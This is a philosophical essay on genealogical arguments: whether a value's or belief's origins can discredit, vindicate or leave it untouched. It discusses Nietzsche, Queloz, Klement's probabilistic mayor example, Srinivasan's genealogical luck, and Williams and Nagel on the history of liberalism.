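They also suggest why Nietzsche would tell so many ugly stories if he thought ugly origins were harmless. The stories frighten readers from stage one into stage two, and his attack on the ascetic ideal in the third essay then moves them to stage three. If so, the stories' accuracy matters less than whether they alarm readers. This would explain the book's tone, but Nietzsche never announces such a plan, and it is hard to reconcile with his promise of a history that can be documented.

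### Whether the damage stops at Christianity

Low origins might discredit only Christian values, because Christians make definite claims about where their morality came from. In an example Prescott-Couch takes from the philosopher Gary Gutting, many believers hold that the Ten Commandments have authority because God gave them to Moses on Mount Sinai. They think God created the obligation by giving the commandments, and did not just report rules that were already binding. If he never gave them, that source of authority does not exist.

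This does not require a general demand for purity. If someone forged my signature on a contract, I owe nothing under it, and I can say so without believing that all obligations must have noble beginnings. Queloz himself writes that Christian morality rested its authority on being a timeless revelation. Since it also told its followers to be truthful, they were likely to look into its history eventually. Queloz and Cueni therefore overstate their case when they say that the commitments behind local debunking are not specific to Christianity.

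But an argument that relies only on Christianity's special claims does limited harm, because a rule can have other support. Prescott-Couch gives the example of a king who claims divine right but whose reign may also prevent civil war. To conclude that the commandments are worthless, a critic would have to add that only a divine origin could give them worth, and that premise endangers secular values as well. Christianity's special claims therefore keep the loss of one justification from spreading to secular values, but not the loss of value that Queloz and Cueni fear.

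### A reason or only a motive

Their case against the demand for pure origins seems to depend on how bad nihilism would be. Kahane criticises people who argued that evolution must be false because it would mean that nothing matters. He says it is irrational to reject an argument's premises because its conclusion is disturbing, and adds that if nothing matters, it doesn't matter that nothing matters. Nietzsche makes a similar point in section 39 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, where he denies that a doctrine is true because it makes people happy, or false because it harms them.

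Queloz and Cueni can answer that the demand is not a factual claim like the theory of evolution. They quote Nietzsche's remark that condemning a thing for its immoral origin is already a moral judgment, and it seems reasonable to evaluate a moral judgment partly by what would follow from accepting it. According to Kahane, Sharon Street argues similarly against objectivism, the view that things are valuable independently of what anyone cares about. She thinks that objectivism, combined with evolution, would leave all our beliefs about value unjustified. She counts this against objectivism because she regards it as a claim about value, which has to fit with the other claims about value we accept.

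This answer helps but does not settle the matter. If every pupil fails a test, the teacher has some reason to think it is badly designed, since it no longer distinguishes good work from bad. But if every candidate at a flying school fails, the school should not lower the pass mark, because the examiners know independently what a pilot has to be able to do. So the nihilist needs an independent reason to believe that values must have pure origins.

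It is hard to think of a reason to believe that values need pure origins. Good things do not, as a general rule, come only from good things, since penicillin came from mould. Most people would also find some moral claims very hard to doubt, such as Kahane's example that it is wrong to set fire to cats for fun. If I am more certain of that claim than I am that values need pure origins, and the two conflict, I should give up the demand for pure origins. I would be doing so because the moral claim is better supported, not because I wish to avoid nihilism. Kahane warns that a feeling of certainty might have a debunking explanation of its own, and a determined nihilist will say that I have assumed what I needed to prove. But the nihilist is asking people to abandon nearly everything they believe about value because of a principle she has not supported.

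Nietzsche might not have minded having only a motive for dropping the demand. In section 4 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, he says that the falseness of an opinion is no objection to it, and that the question is how far it promotes life. Queloz and Cueni want more, because they hold that Nietzsche's argument gives everyone a reason to drop the demand, including people who do not share his values. Those people would do better to reject the demand because it has little support than because its consequences are unpleasant.

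### Nietzsche's scorn for *ressentiment*

Nietzsche's harsh language about *ressentiment* is odd if he thought that low origins do not discredit a value. Queloz and Cueni say that when he calls an origin shameful, he is reporting how it looks to others. That reading fits cruelty well, since he discusses it without much embarrassment, but it does not fit *ressentiment*, which he obviously despises himself.

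Prescott-Couch offers a better explanation, which is that Nietzsche objects to the character that the slaves' values express and to the harm those values do. He points out that the masters had no more reliable a basis for their values than the slaves did. The masters called themselves good because they were pleased with themselves, which is bias. Nietzsche still prefers them, so he cannot be objecting to the slaves' values for having an unreliable basis. *The Will to Nothingness* (2021), by the Nietzsche scholar Bernard Reginster, supports a similar conclusion. In his *Replies to Wallace, Queloz, and Kirwin* (2023), Reginster describes the book as treating *ressentiment* as an expression of the will to power. Nietzsche finds that drive in everyone, masters included, so a value could not be bad simply because it came from that drive.

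On this view, *ressentiment* matters when people still feel it. Someone who admires forgiveness only because he is too weak for revenge has a trait that Nietzsche dislikes, and he learns something about himself if a history helps him notice it. His motive may still not be the main thing wrong with his conduct, since Nietzsche, in *Beyond Good and Evil*, section 32, calls it a prejudice to judge actions by the intentions behind them.

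The scorn therefore fits Queloz and Cueni's reading if Nietzsche directs it at what people are like and what their values do to them. They allow that he criticises Christian values directly, as well as the way people think about values. But some of his abuse in the first essay sounds like contempt for the slaves themselves, who could no longer harm anyone when he wrote, and Loeb's reading explains those passages more simply.

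### Tracing and reducing

Someone who no longer minds low origins may still worry that a genealogy shows her values to be shams. Queloz answers this worry by distinguishing two kinds of genealogy. A non-reductive genealogy explains how a low thing gave rise to a high one or helped it survive. A reductive genealogy also concludes that the high thing is only the low thing in disguise, so that justice, for example, is merely prudence.

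The story of the two villages traces justice to prudence. To learn whether justice is still only prudence, one would have to see what the villagers do when they can cheat safely. If they return a stray goat whose owner could never have found it, they now care about something besides their own security. The reductive account is probably right about them if they keep the goat whenever nobody is watching. The same history could have led to either result, so it cannot by itself show that justice is a sham.

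Queloz's example is James Watson, who admitted to having wanted fame while he worked on the structure of DNA. Queloz argues, following Williams, that this does not mean Watson only pretended to care about the truth, as long as he wanted to be famous for having found it. A reductive account would be fair for a scientist who would have been equally pleased with fame from a successful forgery.

In *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche suggests that good things may owe their value to being "knotted" together with the bad things that seem to be their opposites, and that the two may even be identical. He follows these suggestions with "Perhaps!" and commits himself to neither.

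A genealogy sometimes destroys one idea of something we value highly but leaves a more modest idea of it intact. Foucault is often taken to have shown that reason is nothing but power, but Queloz quotes his reply that if the two were identical, he could have spared himself the trouble of studying how they are related. Suppose a philosopher defines reason as thought that no outside force has influenced, and then learns that affection, fear and a speaker's reputation play some part in every argument anyone has accepted. By her definition, there is no reason, only power. Yet she can still tell the difference between listening to someone and being hit by him. Williams remarks that this difference may disappear in a seminar but comes back sharply when someone hits you. She should change her definition of reason, much as the atheist at stage three changes her idea of what a value has to be.

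### What a genealogy can show without the demand

Queloz and Cueni write that as long as people demand pure origins, the difference between a history that suggests a value is good for us and one that suggests it is harmful is only a difference "between two shades of black". Without that demand, the difference matters. A history can count against a value by showing that the value makes people ill, or that it holds everyone to a rule that suits only a few. Reginster thinks that Nietzsche criticises the ascetic ideal because it defeats the purpose it serves. Prescott-Couch (2024), in *Nietzsche and the Significance of Genealogy*, proposes that a history can also indicate where our moral practices lack unity. He says elsewhere that Nietzsche thought conflicting values exhaust the people who hold them.

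A value's history can also count in its favour. Suppose two villages came to value fairness through an agreement about goats. If the agreement ended the raids between them, and people still have neighbours who could rob them, they have some reason to go on teaching their children to be fair. But if the chiefs of both villages used the agreement to take most of the goats for themselves, people have a reason to check who benefits from it now.

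Queloz and Cueni say that giving up the demand guarantees neither a favourable result nor peace of mind. A person may accept the whole argument and still feel sick on learning what other people suffered for her values. Queloz and Cueni think Nietzsche would measure her strength by how much of this history she can take in while still affirming the values. A value is stable under reflection if people can go on holding it after they learn why they hold it. Compassion might be such a value, even though Nietzsche suspected it did more harm than good.

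## When an origin undermines a belief, supports it or does neither

Origins can matter even to someone who no longer demands noble ones for her values. Queloz (2018), in *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons*, argues that they can do so in two ways. People defend some practices by pointing to how they arose, and the case for these practices is directly weakened if the account turns out to be false. Other practices involve no claims about the past, but learning how one arose may still give the people who follow it a reason to keep it or drop it.

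### Practices that rest on their own history

Catholics hold that a bishop has spiritual authority because he received it from earlier bishops, in an unbroken line that goes back to the Apostles. This doctrine, apostolic succession, makes his authority depend on a historical fact. Similarly, citizens who think a new law is foolish may still feel bound by it because a majority voted for it under the proper rules. Queloz calls such practices genetically justified.

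An argument about one of these practices starts from the account of its past that its followers rely on. The practice keeps its authority if research suggests that this account is true, and loses it if research suggests otherwise. For example, if a recount shows that a motion failed by two votes, the decision loses its authority, however wise the motion was.

A false account of a belief's origin leaves any other support for the belief in place, as with the Ten Commandments. Even a true account may not be enough to support the belief. An unbroken line of bishops would show that today's clergy inherited whatever authority the Apostles had, but not that the Apostles had any.

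Queloz thinks genealogies of these practices will tend either to vindicate or to subvert, because the account in question is either true or false, and a failure to find evidence for it is some evidence against it. But that failure is strong evidence only where we would expect evidence to survive. Records of the earliest bishops are thin, so the absence of a name is weak evidence that there was no such bishop. A historian may have to leave the matter open until someone finds a better document.

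Whether a practice belongs in this group depends on how people defend it now. Some liberals present liberalism as the view that people reach as they learn to reason better. A history in which liberalism spread largely through wars and luck would damage that defence. It would not damage a defence based only on the claim that liberal states treat people less cruelly than other states do.

### Reasons that come from the process

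Queloz proposes a different argument about practices that people do not defend by appeal to their past. The genealogist starts from the fact that a group has some practice and looks for the best explanation of why. The genealogist then asks whether the process described in that explanation gives the group a reason to prefer the practice to the alternatives, which always include giving it up. The genealogy is vindicatory if the process gives such a reason, subversive if it gives a reason to stop, and non-vindicatory if it gives no reason either way.

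Suppose nurses at a hospital count the sponges before a surgeon closes a wound, a practice they began after surgeons had left sponges inside patients. A new nurse who learns this has a reason to keep counting. Suppose the hospital also requires applicants for surgical posts to take a Latin exam, and old minutes show that the governors introduced it to keep out people from poor schools. That history gives the hospital a reason to abolish the exam. In both cases the origin matters because it reveals what effect the practice has, and the inference from origin to present worth fails if conditions have changed so much that the practice no longer has that effect.

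Queloz relies on the best explanation because genealogists seldom know exactly what happened. They can therefore argue without complete records, but a better explanation can overturn their conclusion.

The seven-day week is a plausible example of a neutral result. People who work and trade together have good reason to share some cycle of days, but those needs do not favour seven. The Romans held markets on an eight-day cycle, and revolutionary France tried a ten-day week. Learning this history gives an office worker no reason to prefer seven days to eight. She has reason to stick with seven because everybody else uses it now, regardless of how it began. But for a believer who rests on the seventh day because God did so after creating the world, the week is genetically justified, since his reason for keeping it depends on its origin.

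Concepts and values can have this neutral result because, unlike beliefs, they are neither true nor false. Someone who finds no more reason to accept a belief than to reject it should suspend judgment. The week, by contrast, is a tool, and people can keep using it after learning that another would have worked as well. Queloz calls a practice rationally contingent to the extent that the best explanation of why people have it gives them no reason to prefer it to its rivals. He cites Wittgenstein's remark that to use something without justification is not to use it wrongfully. In his view, contingency disturbs people because they imagine that they should choose the best possible concepts as if they had no particular upbringing. Nobody is in that position, and anyone who was would have no concerns to guide the choice.

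The week is an easy case because little depends on it. A code of honour that requires sons to avenge insults to their fathers is a harder one. If its history gave no reason for or against it, the code would be rationally contingent by Queloz's definition, but there would still be excellent reasons to abandon it, starting with the deaths it causes. A neutral genealogy therefore leaves a practice as open to criticism as it was before.

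### How a history changes the probability of a belief

Klement gives a matching argument for beliefs. If a belief results from a process that produces true beliefs much more often than false ones, it is probably true. Often people have to infer what the process was. Klement, writing in 2002, imagines being sure that the 2004 Olympics will take place in Athens without remembering where he learned it. He knows that he does not usually form such beliefs by guessing. His confidence is therefore evidence that the belief is true, because the best explanation for it is that he read the information in a newspaper or heard it from some other good source.

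Descartes argued in this way for the existence of God. He had the idea of a perfect being and reasoned that something imperfect like himself could not have produced it, so God must have put it in his mind. To defeat the argument, a critic needs only an equally good explanation of the idea, for example that people form it by imagining a person without the usual limitations. As Klement points out, such a reply can resemble the genetic fallacy, but it is legitimate because Descartes himself raised the question of origins. The reply would show that his argument fails but would leave open whether God exists.

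In an invented example, the mayors of 200 out of 1,000 towns take bribes. If you know nothing else about one of these 1,000 mayors, the probability that he takes bribes is 0.2. You then learn that the people of his town believe he does. How much their belief should change that probability depends on how they came to hold it.

Suppose each town has a newspaper whose reporters read the council's accounts. As a result, the probability that people come to believe the mayor takes bribes is 0.8 if he does and 0.1 if he does not. They will believe it in 160 of the 200 towns with corrupt mayors and in 80 of the 800 towns with honest ones. People are right in 160 of these 240 towns, so the probability that this mayor takes bribes rises to about 0.67.

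Now suppose that people got the belief from a defeated rival, who calls the mayor corrupt whatever the mayor has done. They believe the rival with probability 0.8 whether the mayor is corrupt or honest, so they hold the belief in 160 towns with corrupt mayors and 640 with honest ones. The belief is true in 160 of those 800 towns, so the probability that the mayor is corrupt stays at 0.2.

Finally, suppose that the belief comes from building contractors. They protect a corrupt mayor because he sells them contracts, and they spread rumours about an honest one in revenge for turning them away. The probability that people believe the mayor takes bribes is now 0.2 if he does and 0.8 if he does not. The belief is true in only 40 of the 680 towns where people hold it, so the probability that the mayor takes bribes falls to about 0.06.

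Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the same answers more quickly. We divide the probability that people would hold the belief if it were true by the probability that they would hold it if it were false, and multiply the original odds by the result. The odds that the mayor is corrupt start at 1 to 4. The newspaper multiplies these odds by 8, making them 2 to 1. The rival multiplies the original odds by 1, leaving them at 1 to 4, and the contractors multiply them by a quarter, making them 1 to 16.

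Someone who thought the story came from the newspaper, and then finds that it came from the rival, should lower his estimate from 0.67 to 0.2. He should now think the mayor is probably honest, but only because most mayors are. If 700 of the 1,000 mayors took bribes, his estimate after the same discovery should be 0.7, and he should still think that this mayor probably took them. Like the discovery about the rival, a debunking history usually removes the support that the belief seemed to have and leaves the claim as probable as the other evidence makes it.

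Klement makes the same point by distinguishing unreliable processes from what he calls anti-reliable ones. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is unreliable, but its answers are right about half the time. An anti-reliable process, like the contractors' rumours, produces more false beliefs than true ones. Only an anti-reliable process makes a belief less likely to be true than it would have been if nobody had held it. Klement thinks such processes are rare, and gives the example of teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe. Ratcliffe (2025), in *Out of the Fly-Bottle*, suspects that they are more common in politics, since some theories of ideology hold that an unjust society normally gives its members false beliefs about it. The contractors show how this could happen, because the corruption people ought to notice also keeps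 the contractors quiet. But a critic who makes this charge has to show that some such mechanism exists, not just that the belief suits the powerful.

Many cases fall between the newspaper and the rival, because a bad motive often weakens testimony without making it worthless. If the rival sometimes stays silent when the mayor is honest, so that people believe the story with probability 0.8 when it is true and 0.4 when it is false, their belief raises the probability that it is true from 0.2 to 0.33.

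Even a good source may not be enough if the claim is unlikely to begin with. If only 20 of the 1,000 mayors took bribes, the newspapers would lead people to accuse a guilty mayor in 16 towns and an innocent one in 98. So whether a process meets Klement's requirement of producing mostly true beliefs depends on what it is used to investigate as well as on how carefully it is carried out.

In *Political Genealogies for Conspiracy Theories, Debunked*, Stamatiadis-Bréhier (2025) contrasts two real cases. He thinks the history of the belief in a Watergate conspiracy vindicates that belief, because people acquired it from journalists who used proper methods. In contrast, antisemites fabricated *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, which purports to record a Jewish plot to rule the world. He adds that the familiar story that the press brought down President Nixon may be partly a myth. Even if it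 is, the belief in a Watergate conspiracy is still well supported, because congressional investigators, prosecutors and Nixon's own tape recordings also exposed the cover-up.

The *Protocols* purports to be a record of real meetings. This is a claim about the text's own origin, so evidence that the text was fabricated refutes it. The fabrication does not by itself refute the claim that there is a Jewish plot, since a forger could in principle forge evidence for something true. But a forged record is no evidence of a plot, so that claim has only the negligible probability it had without the text.

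Philosophers call evidence that a claim is false a rebutting defeater, and evidence that someone's reasons for the claim are bad an undercutting defeater. Most debunking histories provide undercutting defeaters. Ratcliffe quotes Hanno Sauer's description of such arguments as "essentially about moving the burden of proof around". This description understates how strong they can be. If a belief has only one support and the history removes it, the believer has no case for the belief until he finds another.

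### Xenophanes and indifference to truth

Xenophanes treated Greek religion as something people would have believed whether or not it was true. Srinivasan calls this charge alethic indifference, from the Greek word for truth. It applies to a belief when we have no independent reason to think that the mechanism that produced it yields true beliefs about the subject. She thinks recent evolutionary arguments against morality add little to what Xenophanes said about the gods.

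However, having no reason to think that a mechanism leads to the truth is different from having a reason to think that it does not. We know that the rival would accuse an honest mayor because we can look at towns with honest mayors, but nobody can compare the Greeks' beliefs with the gods. Xenophanes relies on his guess that horses would paint gods like horses. The guess is good, but it assumes that neither the horses nor the Greeks have ever met a god, and a Greek who thought that Athena had appeared to his ancestors would reject that assumption.

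Srinivasan also asks why indifference to truth should deprive a belief of justification. She thinks the critic's best answer is a principle called safety, according to which a person knows something only if her way of forming the belief could not easily have led her to a false one. Someone who looks at a stopped clock at a moment when it is right has a true belief about the time, but she does not know the time, because looking a few minutes later would have misled her. Similarly, the critic says, a person whose moral beliefs come from her upbringing could easily have been brought up differently and held false ones.

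Srinivasan replies that this argument depends on how one describes the person's method. She uses her own feminism as an example. A critic says that she believes what her education taught her, and that a different education would have taught her something else. She answers that her method is to reflect on the experiences of women, herself included, with the help of feminist theory. The critic can object that she assumes feminism is true when she calls this a better method. But he also makes an assumption when he treats her reflection as mere obedience to her teachers. She thinks no description of the method is neutral between them, so a critic who appeals to safety risks assuming what he set out to prove.

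The critic's argument may also be self-defeating. His views about knowledge depend on his education as much as her views about women depend on hers. Srinivasan remarks that people are much more likely to accept the safety principle if they recently studied philosophy at Oxford. If beliefs that depend on upbringing are unjustified, then so is belief in the safety principle, and the critic cannot support his conclusion, though Srinivasan notes that this does not make it false.

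These objections work best against a critic who attacks a whole subject at once. Someone who doubts every moral belief has none left to check the others against, whereas someone who doubts the rival's story about the mayor can check it against the council's accounts, which she trusts independently of the rival. Ratcliffe takes the threat of self-defeat seriously but still accepts that some histories plainly undermine beliefs. If I believe a plane is flying overhead only because somebody put a hallucinogenic drug in my coffee, I should stop relying on that belief, and I don't need to solve the general problem first.

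Safety may also be the wrong test. Stamatiadis-Bréhier discusses an argument by Nader Shoaibi about someone who grows up in a community that reveres a neo-Nazi leader. Because trusting the people around you is generally a reliable way to learn, Shoaibi thinks this person's beliefs could count as safe and therefore justified, although they are plainly bad. Stamatiadis-Bréhier suggests three replies. The first is to describe the method more narrowly, for instance as trusting people who have a good record and answer to other experts. The second is to require that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false. The third, which he prefers, is that a history debunks a belief when the facts do not explain, in the right way, why the person holds it.

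The narrower description helps in this case, but it brings back Srinivasan's question of who gets to describe the method. Asking what people would believe if the claim were false comes closer to the calculation about the mayors and to what seems wrong with the Greeks' belief. This test is hard to apply to morality, though, because nobody can easily say what would be different if cruelty were permissible or harmless to the character. The demand for an explanation avoids that difficulty but raises the question of whether moral facts explain anyone's beliefs, which is a large part of the disagreement about evolution and morality.

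### Genealogical luck

Srinivasan doubts that the critic can show that people lack knowledge, but she thinks he can show them what they assume when they claim to have it. If my upbringing gave me true moral beliefs and other people's gave them false ones, I have been lucky in my history, which she calls genealogical luck.

Such luck is sometimes easy to admit. William Paley, who argued that living things must have had an intelligent designer, died four years before Charles Darwin was born. Anyone who learned about natural selection at school is luckier than Paley, and saying so is not arrogant, because Paley would probably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence.

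Srinivasan is less comfortable about her disagreement with a sincere Catholic theologian who thinks homosexuality is wrong. She doubts she could persuade him by argument alone. They may know the same arguments and care equally about the truth, yet their histories have taught them to see the question differently. If she asks why she should be the lucky one, she can answer only that homosexuality is permissible, which is the point he disputes. She thinks she can still be justified in believing it, and in believing that she has been lucky. But this will not reassure someone who has already begun to doubt the belief and so can no longer use it as a premise.

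Ratcliffe describes a girl from a devout Christian home who meets a Hindu classmate and realises that she would have been a Hindu if she had grown up in the other girl's house. Her faith never fully recovers. Yet she also believes that the earth goes round the sun because adults told her so, and that origin does not undermine the belief. Parents can pass on knowledge as well as error, provided that someone earlier in the chain was in a position to find out the truth. The girl has a reason to ask whether anyone at the beginning of either tradition was in such a position, but meeting her classmate does not answer that question.

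One can avoid the appeal to luck by denying that careful people can be badly wrong about the subject. John Hick, for instance, held that the major religions are all legitimate responses to the same divine reality. On that view, neither girl has to think the other unlucky. However, both would have to give up a belief held by many Christians and Hindus, that a thoughtful and sincere person could be completely mistaken about God.

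Claims to be lucky can also be dangerous. Srinivasan's example is people who think their superior values entitle them to spread democracy with tanks and drones. She has more sympathy for a worker who sees exploitation where his employer sees only a free exchange, and who thinks his position helped him notice it. The worker has a better argument than luck, because he can explain how his job lets him see things his employer has no need to notice, and other people can check whether they are there. The employer may also know things about the business that the worker cannot see, so both have reason to compare what they know.

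### Genealogies with other aims

Koopman (2009), in *Two uses of genealogy*, argues that Foucault wrote his histories of prisons and sexuality to problematise these practices, not to vindicate or undermine them. Problematising practices means showing how they became problems and making those problems easier to examine. Unlike the neutral result about the week, which gives no reason for or against it, such a history is meant to change how people see the practice. In *Genealogy as Critique*, a review of Koopman's later book of that name, Allen explains that the history shows people how they put a practice together, and so gives them some of the tools to remake it. Lorenzini objects that on this account the history leaves people free to act but does not commit them to doing anything. He thinks Foucault's genealogies are also "possibilising", because they recall people who refused to be governed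 in certain ways, and so invite readers to see themselves as part of the same "we" and carry on the struggle. Past resistance shows that resistance is possible, but readers still need some other reason to decide which struggles to join, since people have resisted vaccination as well as tyranny. Ratcliffe doubts that problematising is as neutral as it sounds, since a writer who sets out to shake people's confidence in a practice is already doing something to undermine it.

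## Williams on histories that both sides can see as progress

A history can also be used to compare an outlook with the one it replaced. In a lecture published as *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline* (2000), Williams asked when people on both sides of such a change have reason to see it as an improvement. His question grew out of an argument about whether philosophers need to know any history. Queloz (2017), in *Does Philosophy Have a Vindicatory History?*, recalls that the philosopher Gilbert Harman had a notice on his office door that read "History of Philosophy: Just Say No!" Harman reasoned that physicists get by without the history of physics. Williams thought they can do this only because physics has a particular kind of history.

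### Changes of theory in physics

Williams says that a history can be a history of discovery only if the later outlook can make sense of itself, the earlier outlook and the change from one to the other, in terms that give the holders of both outlooks "reason to recognize the transition as an improvement". He calls an explanation that meets this condition vindicatory. The holders of the earlier outlook need only have such a reason, so an explanation can be vindicatory even if some of them never accept the change.

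In natural science, Williams says, the later theory usually explains the observations that supported the earlier one, and includes the earlier one as a special or limited case. Einstein's theory of relativity does both for Newton's mechanics. Suppose two trains approach each other at speeds *u* and *v*. In Newton's mechanics, a passenger on one train sees the other approach at *u* + *v*. In Einstein's theory, the speed is (*u* + *v*)/(1 + *uv*/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. If each train travels at 100 kilometres an hour, the two answers differ by about one part in a hundred trillion, which is too little for anyone on a railway to have noticed. If two particles approach each other, each at half the speed of light, Newton's answer is the speed of light and Einstein's is four fifths of it.

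Newtonians also had reasons to want a better theory. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that the point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory could explain. Some looked for an unknown planet that might be pulling on Mercury. Einstein's theory of gravity, completed in 1915, gave the right figure without one. The Newtonians had been trying to predict the motions of the planets, so this was a success by their standards as well as his. Williams says that a crisis in science is a crisis of explanation. All parties agree that something needs explaining, and since the eighteenth century they have largely agreed about what would count as an explanation.

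Queloz points out that a change can meet Williams's condition without being a discovery. European merchants who kept accounts in Roman numerals had good reason to welcome the numerals we use now, because they too wanted to multiply large sums. But nobody detected the new numerals the way physicists detected electrons. Queloz therefore distinguishes a history of progress, which meets the condition, from a history of discovery, which must also show that people came to use a concept because they were sensitive to truths about the thing itself. For example, the best explanation of why physicists talk about electrons includes electrons and the instruments that respond to them. He calls any other history a history of change.

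### Liberalism and the old order

Williams's contrasting case is the way liberal ideas such as equal rights replaced the ancien régime, the old European order of kings, nobles and clergy. Liberals today can argue against hierarchy, but when they ask how their ideas prevailed, they find that these forms of argument prevailed along with the ideas. Williams concludes that the liberals did not necessarily win an argument. To win one, they and their opponents would have had to share some aim, such as freedom or reason, that liberal ideas served better. He sees little sign that they shared one, at least until late in the process, because people's ideas of freedom and reason were changing too. The crises that brought down the old order were mostly crises of confidence or legitimacy, in which people stopped accepting the grounds on which others claimed to rule them.

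Suppose a liberal tells a courtier of Louis XIV that kings need their subjects' consent because all people are born equal. The courtier replies that people are obviously not born equal, and that God gave the king his authority. The liberal can still call him wrong, but Williams doubts whether "a tune as thin as this is worth whistling at all". He thinks the liberal would be saying little more than that the courtier's outlook fails by arguments designed to make such outlooks fail.

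That seems too dismissive. Someone who says serfdom was wrong is talking about what lords did to serfs, and her claim may be true and important even if no lord would have agreed with it. Williams's point about persuasion is stronger, since she cannot say that the lords lost by their own standards.

Williams gives only a sketch, and historians would have to settle whether the two sides really shared no aim. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in 1685, many Protestants fled, and his military engineer Vauban urged him to let them return because France was losing soldiers, sailors and trade. Vauban appealed to an aim the king certainly had, although he defended toleration as sound policy, not as a right. The ancien régime also included more people than its rulers. The peasants who complained about feudal dues in 1789 had lived under it all their lives, and many had reason to welcome its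 end without first becoming liberals. Williams leaves room for such cases when he mentions histories that are vindicatory "if only modestly so".

### Liberalism as an achievement of reason

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel thinks liberalism rests on a capacity to reason that everyone shares. Queloz quotes *The Last Word* (1997), where Nagel says that "anyone looking over my shoulder" should be able to see that his thinking is correct if he is really reasoning. In a review of the book, Williams imagined Louis XIV looking over Nagel's shoulder. The king would not recognise the two philosophers' liberal thoughts as correct, and Williams asked whether he really ought to.

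If he ought to, Nagel needs what Williams calls a theory of error, an explanation of why so many people missed a truth that was open to them. As Queloz says, the ancient Greeks did not know about electrons because they lacked the technology, but it is much harder to say what kept them from working out human rights. In *Why Philosophy Needs History* (2002), Williams asks why liberal values appeared only in certain places, and only in the past three centuries or so, if they represent the true moral order of the world. He notes that a similar question about molecular biology has an answer.

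Nagel replied in the London Review of Books in 2006, three years after Williams died. He agreed that it would be unreasonable to accuse everyone who lived before liberalism of wickedness or stupidity, but he argued that moral progress, like scientific progress, may be possible only in stages. He wrote that Thomas Aquinas was no more kept from being a liberal by stupidity than Newton was kept from discovering relativity by it. He did not want to take the analogy further than that.

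His caution is wise, because the analogy leaves out the hardest part, which is explaining what the earlier thinker lacked. Physicists can say what Newton lacked, including a theory of electromagnetism and precise measurements of light. A defender of Nagel has to say what Aquinas lacked, and experience is one candidate. Aquinas thought the authorities could put persistent heretics to death, and he had never seen a country where rival Christian churches lived together in peace, which would have been evidence that heresy need not destroy public order. But he also feared that heretics would corrupt other people's faith and endanger their souls, and evidence about public order would not have removed that fear.

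Nagel's stages also raise a question that, as Queloz notes, Williams left open. If the people at each stage had reason to accept the next, must those at the first stage have reason to accept the last? If not, liberalism could have a history of progress even though Louis XIV had no reason to accept it. However, a series of reasonable steps can lead to a result that nobody at the start would have wanted. For example, a monastery that relaxes its rule a little in every generation, always for a good reason, may end up as a hotel, which its founder would be unlikely to call progress.

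### Rorty's irony

If Williams is right about how liberalism prevailed, a liberal may feel that she holds her views only because of where and when she was born. The American philosopher Richard Rorty recommended that she respond with irony. In Queloz's summary, Rorty's ironist continues to live by her outlook, but when she reflects on it she becomes detached and considers it no better than the alternatives.

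Williams doubts that anyone can divide herself like this. Suppose a woman campaigns against torture in the afternoon and regards her opposition to it as a local custom in the evening. Her evening thoughts will affect how hard she campaigns the next day, unless she forgets about history, in which case she does not need irony.

Williams also thinks irony solves a problem that does not exist. Liberals have cause for disappointment only if a vindicatory history "is what we would really like to have". Williams sees no reason to want one because, as Queloz also argues, people already have an upbringing when they choose an outlook. The history that produced liberalism also produced the people who hold it, and as Williams writes, "We are no less contingently formed than the outlook is".

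A woman who grew up speaking Portuguese did not choose it as the best of all languages, but it would be strange if she therefore felt that it was not really hers. This comparison helps Williams only up to a point, because liberalism implies that censors are making a mistake, while speaking Portuguese implies no such thing about speakers of Finnish.

Williams sees no conflict between acting on an outlook, reflecting on it and studying where it came from. Combining them is hard only in the way that thinking about two things at once is hard. Some convictions, such as the belief that everyone deserves equal consideration, may have nothing more basic to justify them. He says such a conviction is "simply there" for the people who hold it.

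Srinivasan accepts that people must start from where they are, but argues that they need not stay there. To think otherwise, she says, would turn an observation about human limits into a defence of conservatism. Generations of radicals have found it possible and necessary to overturn the outlook they grew up with. She adds that Williams recognised this, and he does say in his lecture that an outlook may be incoherent and that people may become alienated from parts of it. For example, liberals have trouble with the idea of autonomy partly because it comes from an Enlightenment picture of the individual that no longer fully makes sense to them.

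Williams is less flexible about the future. He thinks liberals can imagine a society that has abandoned their central convictions, but can see it only as decline or loss. A nobleman in 1700 might have said the same about a society without ranks, yet some of his descendants were glad to live in one.

The nobleman could also have used Williams's reply to Rorty, since history had made both him and his belief in rank. The reply therefore removes a bad reason for giving up an outlook but gives no good reason for keeping it. Queloz calls this "negative vindication". Historical inquiry clears an outlook of suspicion, so people can go on holding it, but it doesn't show them that the outlook is better than its rivals.

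Ratcliffe takes the anxiety more seriously. Like Williams, he traces it to a mistaken expectation, in his case that our ways of thinking are necessary. But he thinks people have this expectation because the institutions they live under look as if nobody made them and nobody could change them. He considers the anxiety a legitimate response to that situation and expects it to last until the institutions change. If he is right, people could be convinced by Williams's argument and still feel uneasy.

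### Beliefs with no real alternative

The British philosopher David Wiggins uses "vindicatory explanation" in a narrower sense than Williams does. According to Longworth (2021), in *Vindicating Reasons*, Williams asks whether a change was an improvement, while Wiggins asks whether it took people from ignorance to knowledge. For Wiggins, an explanation vindicates a belief if it shows that people came to hold it "because there is no real alternative".

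Arithmetic is one of his models. A child puts seven pebbles next to five others, counts them all and gets twelve. Everyone who understands the question and counts carefully gets the same answer, because no other answer is open to them. This explains why they believe that seven and five make twelve, and it also shows that they are right. If a teacher had drilled the child to say "thirteen", the drill would explain the answer without justifying it.

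Wiggins argues that if moral beliefs can be true, at least some of them must have explanations of this kind. History makes it difficult to explain the belief that slavery is wrong in this way, though it looks like a good candidate. In a passage quoted in the London Review of Books, Williams says that the Greeks mostly thought of slavery as neither just nor unjust. They thought it was necessary, and that being a slave was bad luck. So intelligent people who saw slavery every day found an alternative to condemning it.

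Someone who agrees with Wiggins can reply that the Greeks had not reflected enough. Wiggins writes of an opinion being the only one that would "survive reflection", and the Greek view might not survive once people stop assuming that they need slaves. This is plausible, but the reflection has to include taking the slave's interests as seriously as one's own, which is much of what a slaveholder refuses to do. Unlike a child who can find a miscount by counting again, a slaveholder may reconsider and come to the same conclusion.

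### Reasons that come only afterwards

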